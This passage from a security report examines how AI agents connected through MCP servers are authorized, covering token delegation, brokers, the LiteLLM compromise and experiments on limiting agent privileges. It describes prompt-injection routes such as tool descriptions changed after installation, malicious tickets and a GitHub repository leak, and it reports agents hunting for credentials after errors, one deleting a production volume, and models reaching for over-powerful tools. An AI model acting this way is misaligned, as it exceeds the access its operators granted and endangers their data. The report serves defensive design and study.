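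The NSA overstated the Model Context Protocol's lack of token rules. It wrote that the core specification set no requirements for managing a token's lifecycle, such as expiry and rotation. But the November 2025 version, which the agency cited, already required authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for "public" clients, which cannot keep a secret. Rotation replaces each refresh token after use, which makes a stolen one less useful. The same version recommended short-lived access tokens, and the July version keeps both provisions.

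The agency was right that much remains unspecified, including how to revoke a token. It recommends adding signatures and expiry times to individual messages, so that an attacker cannot alter a message or resend an old one. The July changes do not include these measures.

Another weakness is that users often approve a server once and never hear about later changes to its tools. The NSA cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless tool at installation and changed the tool's instructions after the second use. The July rules let a client ask to be notified when a server's tool list changes, but do not require it to seek the user's approval again. A host could still compare the new descriptions with the ones the user approved and ask again if they differ.

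The NSA found that many implementations keep few logs or none. It recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The July version of MCP discourages new use of the protocol's logging feature, which sent messages from the server to the client, and suggests OpenTelemetry instead, a common standard for tracing requests through several programs. The protocol now documents how to attach trace information to MCP requests. Operators can use this information to connect an agent's tool call to the database query that followed, which would have been hard with separate logs, but they are not required to keep such records.

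Some of the agency's most useful advice does not depend on the protocol. The agency recommends running each tool in a sandbox with access only to the files and networks it needs, and sending outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only approved addresses. The proxy could block one route for stolen data to leave, although an agent could still post the data to an approved site.

### How many servers follow the rules

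Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet. About 41 percent offered their tools without authentication, 29 percent used fixed tokens or keys, and 30 percent used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system its owner had meant to keep internal.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found much lower use of OAuth. About 92 percent of the 414 servers tested in July 2026 did not use it. The two samples are not directly comparable, because Padilla tested how tools behaved, which is easier on servers open to anyone. The sample therefore probably overrepresents such servers. About 42 percent of the servers found in one scan had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hasty deployment without security review, but many may have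 been short experiments.

Servers that use OAuth can still have flaws. All 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one, and 97 percent had a flaw in automatic client registration. But the researchers chose only servers that supported automatic registration, because they could not test the others at scale, so their results are little evidence about servers that use the newer method or register clients by hand.

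Neither study measured how many servers check a token's audience. WorkOS (2026), which sells login services, wrote in September that developers still widely omitted this check and the matching request from the client, but it gave no figures. Both studies also collected their data too early to show the effect of the July rules. According to Zuplo, servers have begun to adopt the July version but few clients have. The new protection against mix-up attacks depends on clients adopting it, because the client has to perform the check.

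### How much should the protocol enforce?

The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This position is reasonable because a protocol defines the messages that programs exchange, and cannot make a company keep its logs or a user read a prompt. Security needs also vary across MCP's uses. A server that reports public weather data does not need a login, and a server on a developer's own machine can often rely on that machine's protections.

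MCP's designers allowed these differences. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) counts 275 clauses in the mid-2025 specification, and 138 of them use softer words than "must". Many of the mandatory clauses apply only to certain kinds of server.

Stricter rules could also reduce security, because a developer who cannot get OAuth to work may use a fixed key with broad permissions, or no login at all. *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a talk from Arcade, which sells tools for connecting agents to other services, lists three steps for setting up a fixed key and six for OAuth.

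Hosting platforms can make the safer choice easier. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers on Smithery, which puts an OAuth login in front of every server it hosts. Elsewhere, 35 percent of the sampled servers were open. That was only seven servers, but the difference fits the paper's explanation that the platform's default mattered more than each developer's habits. A platform can protect thousands of servers this way, although Smithery's earlier hosting token also put thousands at risk at once.

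But some protections work only if programs built by different companies cooperate. The audience check, for example, depends on the client, the authorization server and the MCP server, so an operator cannot set it up alone. Exchanging roles and telling users about changed tools also require clients and servers to agree on a method, so the NSA has a strong case for adding them to MCP. Logging, sandboxing and the choice of downstream credentials are better left to operators, who know what their data is worth and what each server needs to do. MCP could still require a login on every remote server unless its operator explicitly declares it public. That rule would let the weather server stay open and might have protected those 5,000 customer records.

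## Acting for a named user: delegated tokens, brokers and gateways

The main alternative to a shared service account is a token, presented by the MCP server, that names the employee it is working for. A database behind the server can then apply the same limits as if that employee had logged in directly.

### How a token exchange works

The usual way to get such a token is token exchange, an extension of OAuth that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the RFC in January 2020.

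Suppose Maria, who works in customer support, asks an agent to summarize her open tickets. The agent reaches the ticket tracker through a bridge service, and the exchange goes as follows:

1. Maria signs in, and the bridge service receives a token that identifies her. It also has a token that identifies the agent.
2. The bridge sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for permission to read tickets in the tracker. It also proves its own identity. Otherwise, anyone who stole Maria's token could trade it for others.
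3. The authorization server checks the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token may include a field that says who is allowed to do so.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for the tracker. It may grant fewer permissions than the bridge requested, but it must then say which ones it granted.
5. The bridge sends the new token to the tracker along with the request.

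The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "exp": 1790000000
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field names Maria, and the `act` (actor) field names the agent. The other fields specify which service should accept the token, what the token allows and when it expires. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

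The agent's token is optional. Without it, the new token names only Maria, and the tracker cannot distinguish her requests from the agent's. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and they use "delegation" for the case where the new token names both Maria and the agent. Delegation is better for agents because an investigator can later see whether Maria or her agent closed a ticket.

A bridge can also request one token for several systems, but such a token quickly becomes too broad. The request covers every combination of scope and system, so three scopes at four systems make 12 permissions. The standard therefore advises limiting these requests, particularly the number of systems they include.

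### How the tracker applies Maria's limits

When the request arrives, the tracker checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It then looks up what Maria may do. If U is the set of Maria's permissions, G is what the company allows the agent to do, and S is what the token's scope allows, the agent should be able to use only:

U ∩ G ∩ S

Maria may be allowed to read and edit tickets from her own region. If the agent's delegated token allows only reading, the agent can read those tickets but cannot edit them or open tickets from other regions. If a stranger submits a ticket telling the agent to fetch records from another region, the tracker would refuse the request because Maria cannot see those records.

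This works only if some system checks Maria's permissions. A tracker that checks only the scope would let the agent read every ticket, and including Maria's name would only improve the logs.

The company also needs a reliable way to identify the agent. With workload identity, the infrastructure verifies a running program's identity, much as cloud platforms do for the agents they host. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a widely used system that checks a program's properties before issuing it a short-lived certificate. The program can use that certificate to request other credentials.

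A workload identity shows which program is running but not what it will do next. An agent that has read a malicious ticket still has a valid certificate, so the limits on Maria and the token are still needed.

### Narrowing permissions at each hop

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that each such hop must narrow the permissions and never widen them. If S₀ is what the user granted and S₁ and S₂ are the permissions of the next two agents, then:

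S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

For example, a coordinating agent that fixes bugs may need to read tickets and change code. If it asks a helper to summarize the tickets, the helper needs only to read them. A malicious ticket could still mislead a helper with read-only access, but the helper could not change any code. The coordinating agent can change code, so it must treat the helper's summary as cautiously as the ticket itself.

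Token exchange lets a service request a narrower token at each hop but does not require it. Surapani and colleagues describe an alternative called macaroons, which are tokens that an agent can add restrictions to before passing them on. A coordinating agent could limit a helper to one system, a few uses or the next ten minutes without requesting a new token. The restrictions work only if the receiving system can interpret them.

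Ordinary scopes are often too coarse for this kind of narrowing. A scope for sending email doesn't limit who may receive the message or what it may be about. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe a specific transaction, such as one message to one address. But a person or program still has to turn a request like "send the report to the team" into those details, and if the model does it, a prompt injection could change them.

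### Why chains of agents remain unsolved

A token can list earlier agents by nesting one `act` field inside another. If Maria's agent passes work to a contractor's agent, which passes it to a third, the token sent to the tracker can list all three. Under the standard, however, earlier actors are "informational only", so the tracker must base its decision on the user and the current agent. A company that follows the standard therefore cannot use this list to refuse every request that has passed through an outside contractor.

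Token exchange also does not solve revocation along a chain, because it does not link the old token to the new one. If an earlier token is revoked, later tokens may keep working until they expire. Short lifetimes reduce this problem but do not remove it, especially if an agent can do serious damage in a few seconds.

The chain may also fail to pass along the user's identity. Surapani and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that gives only part of the task to a helper, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person. The tool can authenticate the helper but cannot verify whether the user authorized the action. When several companies run the agents, each company must also decide whose statements about the user to trust. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such chains.

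Several IETF drafts address parts of the problem. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and replaced it with its own draft. The July text (IETF, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and identifies gaps rather than defining a new protocol.

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking the list of agents over several exchanges. They propose six profiles for doing so, some of which reveal every agent while others reveal only some. A full list helps an investigator, but it may also reveal more about how a company works than the company wants to share with an outside service.

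*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name the acting agent in different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover identity across organizations, evidence of the user's consent, and delegation over several hops. These two drafts and the one by Prasad and colleagues were individual proposals, so companies that adopt them now may have to change their systems later.

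### Okta's salary test

Even with a single agent, token exchange does not guarantee that anyone checks the user's permissions. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a June test with an MCP server for salary data. The server's three scopes let an agent read the user's own pay, read everyone's pay, or change anyone's pay.

Okta set up the same agent in two ways. In one, it registered the agent as an ordinary service application and used token exchange. In the other, it gave the agent its own identity and used Cross-App Access, a method that Okta helped develop. Charlie, an engineer, could read only his own pay, while Alice, who planned compensation, could read everyone's but not change any of it.

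| User and requested permission | Ordinary service application | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie: read his own pay | Granted | Granted |
| Charlie: also read everyone's pay | Granted | Denied |
| Charlie: also read and change everyone's pay | Granted | Denied |
| Alice: read her own pay | Granted | Granted |
| Alice: also read everyone's pay | Granted | Granted |
| Alice: also change everyone's pay | Granted | Denied |

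The service application could therefore get Charlie a token for reading the chief executive's salary or changing anyone's pay. The token named Charlie as the user, but the authorization server had checked only the application's permissions before issuing it, not Charlie's.

With Cross-App Access, the company's identity provider, which handles employee logins, issued a signed statement, valid for five minutes, that named both Charlie and the agent. The agent presented it to the salary server's authorization server, which checked Charlie's permissions and refused the request.

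Okta sells a product that works this way, so it had a commercial reason to present the service application as unsafe. The decoded tokens are good evidence that the tested setup had a serious flaw, but they do not show that token exchange is unsafe in general. The standard lets an authorization server apply its own policy, which could include the user's permissions. Cross-App Access itself uses token exchange, according to the IETF working group draft that defines it, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026).

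The salary server could also have caught the problem by looking up Charlie's permissions before returning any records, since the token identified him. Okta published the tokens but no salary records, so the test does not show how a server with its own check would have responded.

The safer setup rejected Charlie's excessive requests completely, although he was entitled to read his own pay. An agent that habitually asks for every available permission would therefore get nothing, which could be frustrating but gives developers a good reason to request only what a task needs.

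Okta also tested Bob, who ran finance and could read and change everyone's pay. Both setups gave his agent all three permissions. Okta called this correct, and under the company's policy it was, but a malicious document could still lead Bob's agent to change someone's salary. A user's own permissions are only an upper limit on what the agent should be allowed to do. If Bob asks for a summary, his agent should get a token that only allows reading.

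Okta compares its test with the PocketOS deletion and suggests that binding an agent to its user would limit such damage. That binding probably would not have helped PocketOS, because its founder could presumably delete the production volume himself.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its government partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also advise developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They advise operators to keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key not in it.

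The agencies recommend checking each request against a central policy while the agent runs. In one of their scenarios, a company connects an outside scheduling program to an agent that handles support tickets. An attacker compromises the program and reaches sensitive account functions because the agent relies on permission decisions made when it started. The attacker then moves to agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request again could have blocked access to the account functions, and better separation between the agents could have kept the attacker from reaching billing and refunds.

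The agencies recommend setting expiry times for delegations and recording who granted which permissions. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Credentials should expire when a job is complete, and extra rights granted for one part of a task should end as soon as that part is done. This would limit how much access a forgotten agent could keep.

A slow approval process could undermine the registry. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy rules drive people to create agents in secret, often with shared keys that make the agents' actions impossible to trace. They recommend making it easier to register an agent than to avoid registration. For example, a company could approve a read-only agent automatically and save human review for agents that can make payments or delete records.

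### Brokers and gateways

Companies can follow some of this advice by using a credential broker, a service that keeps keys away from agents. Some brokers make calls on an agent's behalf, so the agent never receives a credential. Others give the agent a short-lived token and let it make the call itself. A broker that makes the calls can work with older services that accept only a permanent key, but it also has to handle all the data that passes between the agent and those services.

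A gateway sits between agents and the systems they use and checks every call. It might allow an agent to read a customer's record but block it from exporting the whole table. One product can be both a broker and a gateway, and many bridge services could take on either role. A gateway is effective only if agents have no other way to reach those systems. The PocketOS agent called Railway directly, so a gateway would not have checked the call.

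In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes a broker he has proposed to the IETF in an individual draft. One part of the broker approves or denies requests but has no access to credentials. Another part issues credentials, but only after receiving a signed approval. Each credential lasts seconds or minutes and works only with the agent's own cryptographic key.

Hartman's example is an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong, and notifies the team on call. Without a broker, the agent holds permanent keys for all four systems. A broker lets it request a 60-second token to read the AWS data, then make a separate request for the database. An attacker who takes over the agent between the two requests would have only the AWS token, according to Hartman.

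The design protects well against stolen credentials but less well against a misled agent. The agent still has its genuine identity, so an attacker could have it ask the broker for database access. Hartman's broker would approve low-risk requests automatically, though it would also check whether a request fits the agent's usual behavior. Riskier requests would require a person's approval, including a multi-factor login for destructive changes. The separation between systems therefore depends on the broker detecting inappropriate requests.

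Hartman also proposes planting fake credentials where a compromised agent might find them. If anyone tries to use one, the broker revokes the agent's access and alerts the security team. At PocketOS, a fake token could have exposed the agent's search for credentials if the agent had tried it before finding the real one.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A broker or gateway can itself concentrate a dangerous amount of privilege in one place. LiteLLM, a popular gateway to different companies' AI models, often holds keys for many of those companies. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

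LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code for stealing credentials. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets on the machine and sent them to an outside address. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected machine.

The attackers got in through LiteLLM's own security checks. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's automated build system ran a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained permanent keys for publishing the software. The scanner could read these keys, though it did not need them. LiteLLM had also not pinned the scanner to a known version, so the build system could pick up the compromised one automatically.

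LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, and reports more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's timing is probably more reliable, since PyPI quarantined the packages. As with Anthropic's Postgres server, the number of downloads probably far exceeds the number of users.

Hartman's argument that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM gathered long-lived credentials in one place is only partly right. The malicious code stole credentials from any machine that installed the package, including machines that used LiteLLM only as part of another program. Customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service were unaffected, as were those who used its official ready-made gateway package, which used fixed versions of its components and so did not pick up the malicious release.

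However, a company that ran its own gateway on one of the malicious versions could have lost all the keys on that machine at once. The build system is an even clearer example of concentrated privilege, because one compromised scanner could reach the keys for publishing software to thousands of users.

OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) describes a second flaw, which affected the gateway directly. It was another SQL injection, in the code that checked callers' keys, so an attacker could exploit it without logging in. Dholakia and Jaffer say in *Security Update* that the damage would depend on the database's permissions and contents, and on whether outsiders could reach the gateway.

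*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw targeted attacks within 36 hours of the flaw's disclosure. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes the view that companies should assess a component with this much authority "like a secrets manager". The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6. These included 1.83.0, the clean version LiteLLM released after the March attack, so customers who had moved to it had to update again.

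The two incidents call for different update policies. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new versions, which would have avoided the malicious packages. But waiting three days to install the later fix could have left a gateway open to attack. PyPI therefore recommends exempting security updates from the wait, as some update tools already do.

### Is one guarded point better than many?

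Supporters of brokers and gateways argue that one well-guarded service is easier to audit and shut off than keys stored on many machines. Okta, for example, promotes the ability to revoke an agent's access everywhere at once. A central log can also show which agent used which permission, whereas records on separate machines may be missing or hard to compare.

The argument is strongest when the alternative is to copy the same keys to many machines. Suppose a company runs agents on 20 machines, and each machine has the same five keys. If each has a 1 percent chance of a break-in during a year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that an intruder gets all five keys is:

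1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

A central broker with the same five keys would be safer if its own chance of a break-in were below 18 percent. Replacing the keys after a break-in would also be easier, because the company would not have to update 20 machines.

If each machine has its own narrow credential, a break-in at one machine exposes only that machine's permissions, while a break-in at the broker could expose everyone's. The company would need to weigh the broker's better logs and faster revocation against the risk of a much larger loss. For a company with two simple agents, separate narrow credentials may be the better choice. With hundreds of agents, managing separate credentials by hand could easily lead someone to reuse a broad key.

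The LiteLLM attack partly supports both sides. The central registry could quarantine the malicious packages for everyone, but it could not recover credentials that had already leaked. The hosted services that lost customers' tokens had the same problem. A company can reduce this risk by designing its gateway so that there are few permanent keys to steal.

### Gateways without permanent keys

Token exchange lets a gateway avoid storing a permanent key for each system. The gateway uses the current user's token to request a short-lived one for the next system, then discards the new token after use. An intruder could still misuse the tokens of people who are active during the break-in. The intruder might also steal any permanent secret the gateway uses to request exchanges, so the gateway should prove its identity with a short-lived certificate instead.

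| Design | What the gateway holds | What an intruder in the gateway could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored keys | Permanent keys for each system | Copy the keys and use them elsewhere until someone revokes them |
| Token exchange | Current users' tokens and a way to prove its own identity | Act for active users, within the limits that the authorization server enforces |
| Workload identity for the gateway's own tasks | A short-lived certificate | Use the gateway's permissions while still inside, and briefly afterward |
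| Separate broker | Short-lived tokens from the broker | Request more tokens, subject to the broker's policy |

A separate broker moves the permanent keys out of the gateway, but the broker may still have to store them. Hartman's split design protects the keys if an attacker takes over only the part that makes decisions. An attacker who takes over the part that issues credentials could use any permanent keys stored there without approval. The design therefore works best with systems that accept short-lived tokens.

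PyPI's Trusted Publishing is a practical example. A software project tells PyPI which automated release process to trust, so it doesn't need to store a permanent publishing key. The platform that runs the process confirms its identity to PyPI, which then issues a short-lived token for the release. LiteLLM adopted this method after the attack. If it had done so earlier, there would have been no permanent PyPI key for the compromised scanner to steal.

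An attacker inside the release process could still request a valid token. LiteLLM therefore also separated its security scans from publishing, so a compromised scanner can no longer reach the release process. PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release.

Many services still accept only permanent API keys, which a company has to store somewhere. It can keep them in a broker that makes the calls itself and use a separate broker for especially sensitive systems. An intruder who takes over the broker for the ticket tracker would then have no key for payroll.

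## Surveys and experiments on limiting agents to what a task needs

People can limit a token to what a task needs only if they know what the task needs. Researchers have tried to measure how much unneeded access agents have, and have tested ways to reduce it while an agent works. The measurements are still rough because the code of many MCP servers is public, but the credentials that companies give them are not.

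### How common is excess access?

Excess access appears to be normal in ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that identities on several cloud platforms used only 1 percent of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows. Few of these identities and workflows are likely to be AI agents, but agents often run under the same kinds of account.

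*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents a scanner that searches an MCP server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as writing files or running commands. The scanner can also run the server in a sandbox, send it hostile input and record what happens. On a benchmark of 491 samples of tools with malicious descriptions, it found signs of risky abilities in 367, or 74.7 percent. The paper does not estimate how many servers have too much access.

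The researchers also tried the scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code search flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it could not yet analyze. The sandbox test flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to planted instructions, so the test may have reacted to something all five do rather than to their particular flaws. The set included no safe servers, so the result gives no rate of false alarms. The scanner also can't tell whether a server needs the abilities it detects, so it could flag a backup server for writing files even though its task requires that.

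In October, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) published a much larger survey, *My Credentials, Please*. They started with nine registries of MCP servers and narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| All listings | 21,097 |
| Open-source listings | 17,919 |
| Local open-source servers the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers they sorted by function | 4,806 |
| Servers that could use files but were not in the file-handling category | 787 |

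The last group makes up 16.4 percent of the categorized servers. A language model assigned the categories and recorded whether each server's tools read files, wrote files or accepted file paths.

The researchers call the mismatch a coarse screening signal. Some of the 787 servers it flags, 16.4 percent of servers, may need the access they have. For example, a server that gives an agent a memory has to save it somewhere. The researchers did not measure the signal's accuracy because nobody has an independent set of correct labels.

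They did check two other classifiers by hand, on about 300 examples each, but those error rates don't apply to the 16.4 percent figure. The first classifier flags tools that reach beyond their stated purpose. It was correct for 99.5 percent of the tools it flagged and found 97.1 percent of the true cases. The second flags path checks that an attacker could get around. It was correct for 95.3 percent of the checks it flagged and found 99.3 percent of the true cases.

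The sample is also lopsided. Of the servers that started, about 97 percent used Python or Node, a system for running JavaScript, and 84 percent came from one registry. The survey does not cover hosted services like Asana's.

Surveys of published code cannot show how much excess access agents have in practice. A registry lists each server once, regardless of how many companies run it. The code also does not show which token an operator supplied, whether the server runs in a sandbox, or which tools the host has turned off, so a server with flawless code would look safe even if its operator had given it an administrator's key.

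### From a warning sign to a confirmed leak

The survey's strongest evidence comes from tests on selected servers. The researchers worked out which folders a tool needed, placed a fake secret outside them, and required three results:

1. Without a sandbox, a hostile request returned the secret.
2. In a sandbox limited to the necessary folders, a normal request still worked.
3. In the same sandbox, the hostile request failed.

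The researchers confirmed 150 cases. In 136 of them, the server's response contained the exact secret. The other 14 were confirmed by different evidence, such as a changed file. In 38 cases, the hostile request bypassed a check in the tool, so having a check is only weak evidence that a tool is safe.

The 150 cases are real flaws, but they do not show how common such flaws are, because the researchers chose the most promising candidates to test. The results also cannot support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that sandboxes reliably enforce such limits, because a case counted only if the sandbox had stopped it. The researchers did not measure how often they had identified the right folders.

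One of the confirmed flaws was in Anthropic's Git server, where Cyata had reported other path problems. The tool that stages files for a commit accepted files from outside the repository, and another tool could then show their contents to the agent. Anthropic fixed this in version 2026.1.14. Users on the December version, which fixed the problems Cyata reported, needed to update again.

### Showing agents what their tools can do

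An agent with several suitable tools can use more access than a task needs, even if its operator has approved every tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labeling tools with their privilege reduces this, and whether the labels work better than an instruction to prefer less access.

The experiment used 544 scenarios from ToolPrivBench, a public benchmark. In each, the agent can complete the task with any of six tools, three standard and three far more powerful. To change one employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal HR system or write directly to the company's database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. The powerful tools always work.

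Eight models went through the scenarios under five conditions:

- no extra information
- a label on each tool, giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10
- an instruction to use the least access necessary and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level
- both the labels and the instruction
- an irrelevant label that gave the tool's response time

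Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest gain in tasks finished without a powerful tool.

| Outcome for Qwen3.5-397B | No information | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool only after trying every standard one | 38.8% | 53.9% | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
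| Did not finish | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

The labels halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying their use until the agent had tried each standard tool once and received three errors. The irrelevant labels did not reduce early use on any of the eight models, so the content of the real labels mattered.

On all eight models, the instruction led to a higher share of tasks finished without a powerful tool than the labels did, by about 6 to 22 percentage points. Combining the two gave the best result on five models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the instruction alone, and Llama-3.1-8B did best with neither.

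The comparison is biased toward the instruction, though, because the instruction included advice to retry after an error, and in this benchmark a retry always works. A label such as "administer, cost 9" includes no such advice. Some of the instruction's advantage may therefore come from the advice to retry, not from the principle of least privilege.

Errors had a large effect. When every tool worked the first time, two of the smaller models used a powerful tool in 6 to 8 percent of scenarios. When there were errors and the models had no labels or instruction, they did so in 70 and 88 percent. The PocketOS agent also began searching for a token after an error.

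The benchmark also counts some sensible behavior as failure. Without extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9 percent of tasks, because it usually tried each standard tool once and then reported the errors to the user. Many users would prefer that to having the model write directly to the company database.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, drafted the labels, and an independent rater agreed with its labels for 82 percent of the access types in a sample. The two smaller Qwen models kept most of the benefit even when the researchers replaced 30 percent of the costs with random numbers. But an agent that responds to labels can also follow false labels, so they must come from a source that an attacker cannot edit.

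### A budget for access

Labels and instructions do not stop an agent from using a tool. In their proposal for "elastic" least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues combine visible costs with limits that the agent cannot ignore. The agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a short time. A separate program issues the credentials, charges the agent's budget for every minute it holds them, and takes them back when the budget runs out. The cost per minute is:

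s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change other systems. These are nearly the same as Willison's three conditions. If p is the fraction of the three already present, then:

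s = 1 / (1 − p)

The value of s is 1.5 with one condition present and 3 with two. The program rejects any request that would complete the set, whatever the agent's budget.

Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input, and now has to repair a public project. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units of its budget per minute. Adding permission to write introduces a way to send data out, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. The agent can save most of its budget by finding the problem first and asking for write access only when it has a fix. In the researchers' example, this uses 93 units and gives the agent six minutes of write access, while requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

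They also simulated an attack like the one on GitHub's MCP server. The rule against combining all three conditions stopped the agent from publishing private code, but the agent had gained access to eight private repositories by the time its budget ran out. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the system's behavior, so the simulation is not evidence that the system works with real agents.

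The rule would also block the public fix in the GitHub example, which needs all three conditions, unless the owner approved an exception. It is still unknown whether agents would use such a budget sensibly. In the companion experiment, agents saw fixed labels and nothing was enforced, so it did not test a budget where the amount each permission uses depends on what the agent already holds.

### AgenTRIM: fewer tools at each step

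A system can also hide powerful tools until the agent needs them. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into low-risk tools, which only read, and high-risk tools, which change something. After the agent proposes its next calls, AgenTRIM selects which tools the agent may use.

| Calls the agent proposes | Tools it may use |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk calls | All low-risk tools |
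| Only high-risk calls | Only the proposed tools |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait |

A separate model, the judge, must also approve each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. If a user asks the agent to summarize a file and the file contains an instruction to send money, the judge should detect that a payment is not part of the task. However, the progress summary is based partly on tool output, so an attacker's text could still influence the judge.

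The researchers tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 629 versions of them that contain attacks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. AgenTRIM cut the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 24.3 to 2.3 percent. Tasks took 8.84 seconds instead of 4.92 and cost about twice as much.

AgenTRIM also raised the share of tasks the agent completed, from 71.1 to 77.1 percent without attacks and from 60.4 to 69.2 percent under attack. The progress summary, which discourages the agent from calling the same tool repeatedly, is a more likely explanation than the restrictions alone. When the researchers removed the summary, the agent completed significantly fewer tasks.

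Most of the remaining successful attacks got the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classifies web visits as reading, so the judge never examined them, although a web request can also send data out. An operator can label web access as high-risk, but ordinary browsing then triggers more checks. Treating every tool as high-risk substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

In the GitHub demonstration, the default rules would have let Claude read the private repositories, and only the judge could have stopped it from putting their contents in a public pull request. A rule limiting Claude to one repository would have stopped the attack earlier, without relying on a model's judgment.

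### PAuth: permission for a single task

AgenTRIM decides whether an agent may make a payment, while PAuth also checks the amount and the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each service works out from the user's request exactly which calls to expect.

In their example, a user asks an agent to check the balance of a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from an account at Chase. An ordinary OAuth token would let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. Even a delegated token that names the user might not help, because the user is also free to transfer any amount. PAuth handles the task as follows:

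1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent cannot alter it. Both banks receive the signed text.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. The model sees the request and the list of available tools but no web pages or emails, so an attacker cannot plant instructions there.
3. Ordinary software extracts the conditions for a payment from that program. If b is the Citi balance, b must be over $1,000, the amount must be b ÷ 4, and the recipient must be the user's Citi card.
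4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and passes on the signed balance. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user whether to proceed. The user does not have to confirm the balance or do the division. A more detailed token could not express this limit in advance, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

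Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo. They also made 634 calls that did not fit the tasks, for example by changing a recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. When they worded the tasks clearly, PAuth allowed all 100 without asking the user. For each of the 634 wrong calls, the service asked the user, who could still approve the call.

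The researchers wrote the wrong calls themselves instead of having attackers mislead an agent. This is a fair test because PAuth checks each call without trusting the agent that made it. But the perfect score depends on the request being clear and correctly translated.

### Unclear and manipulated requests

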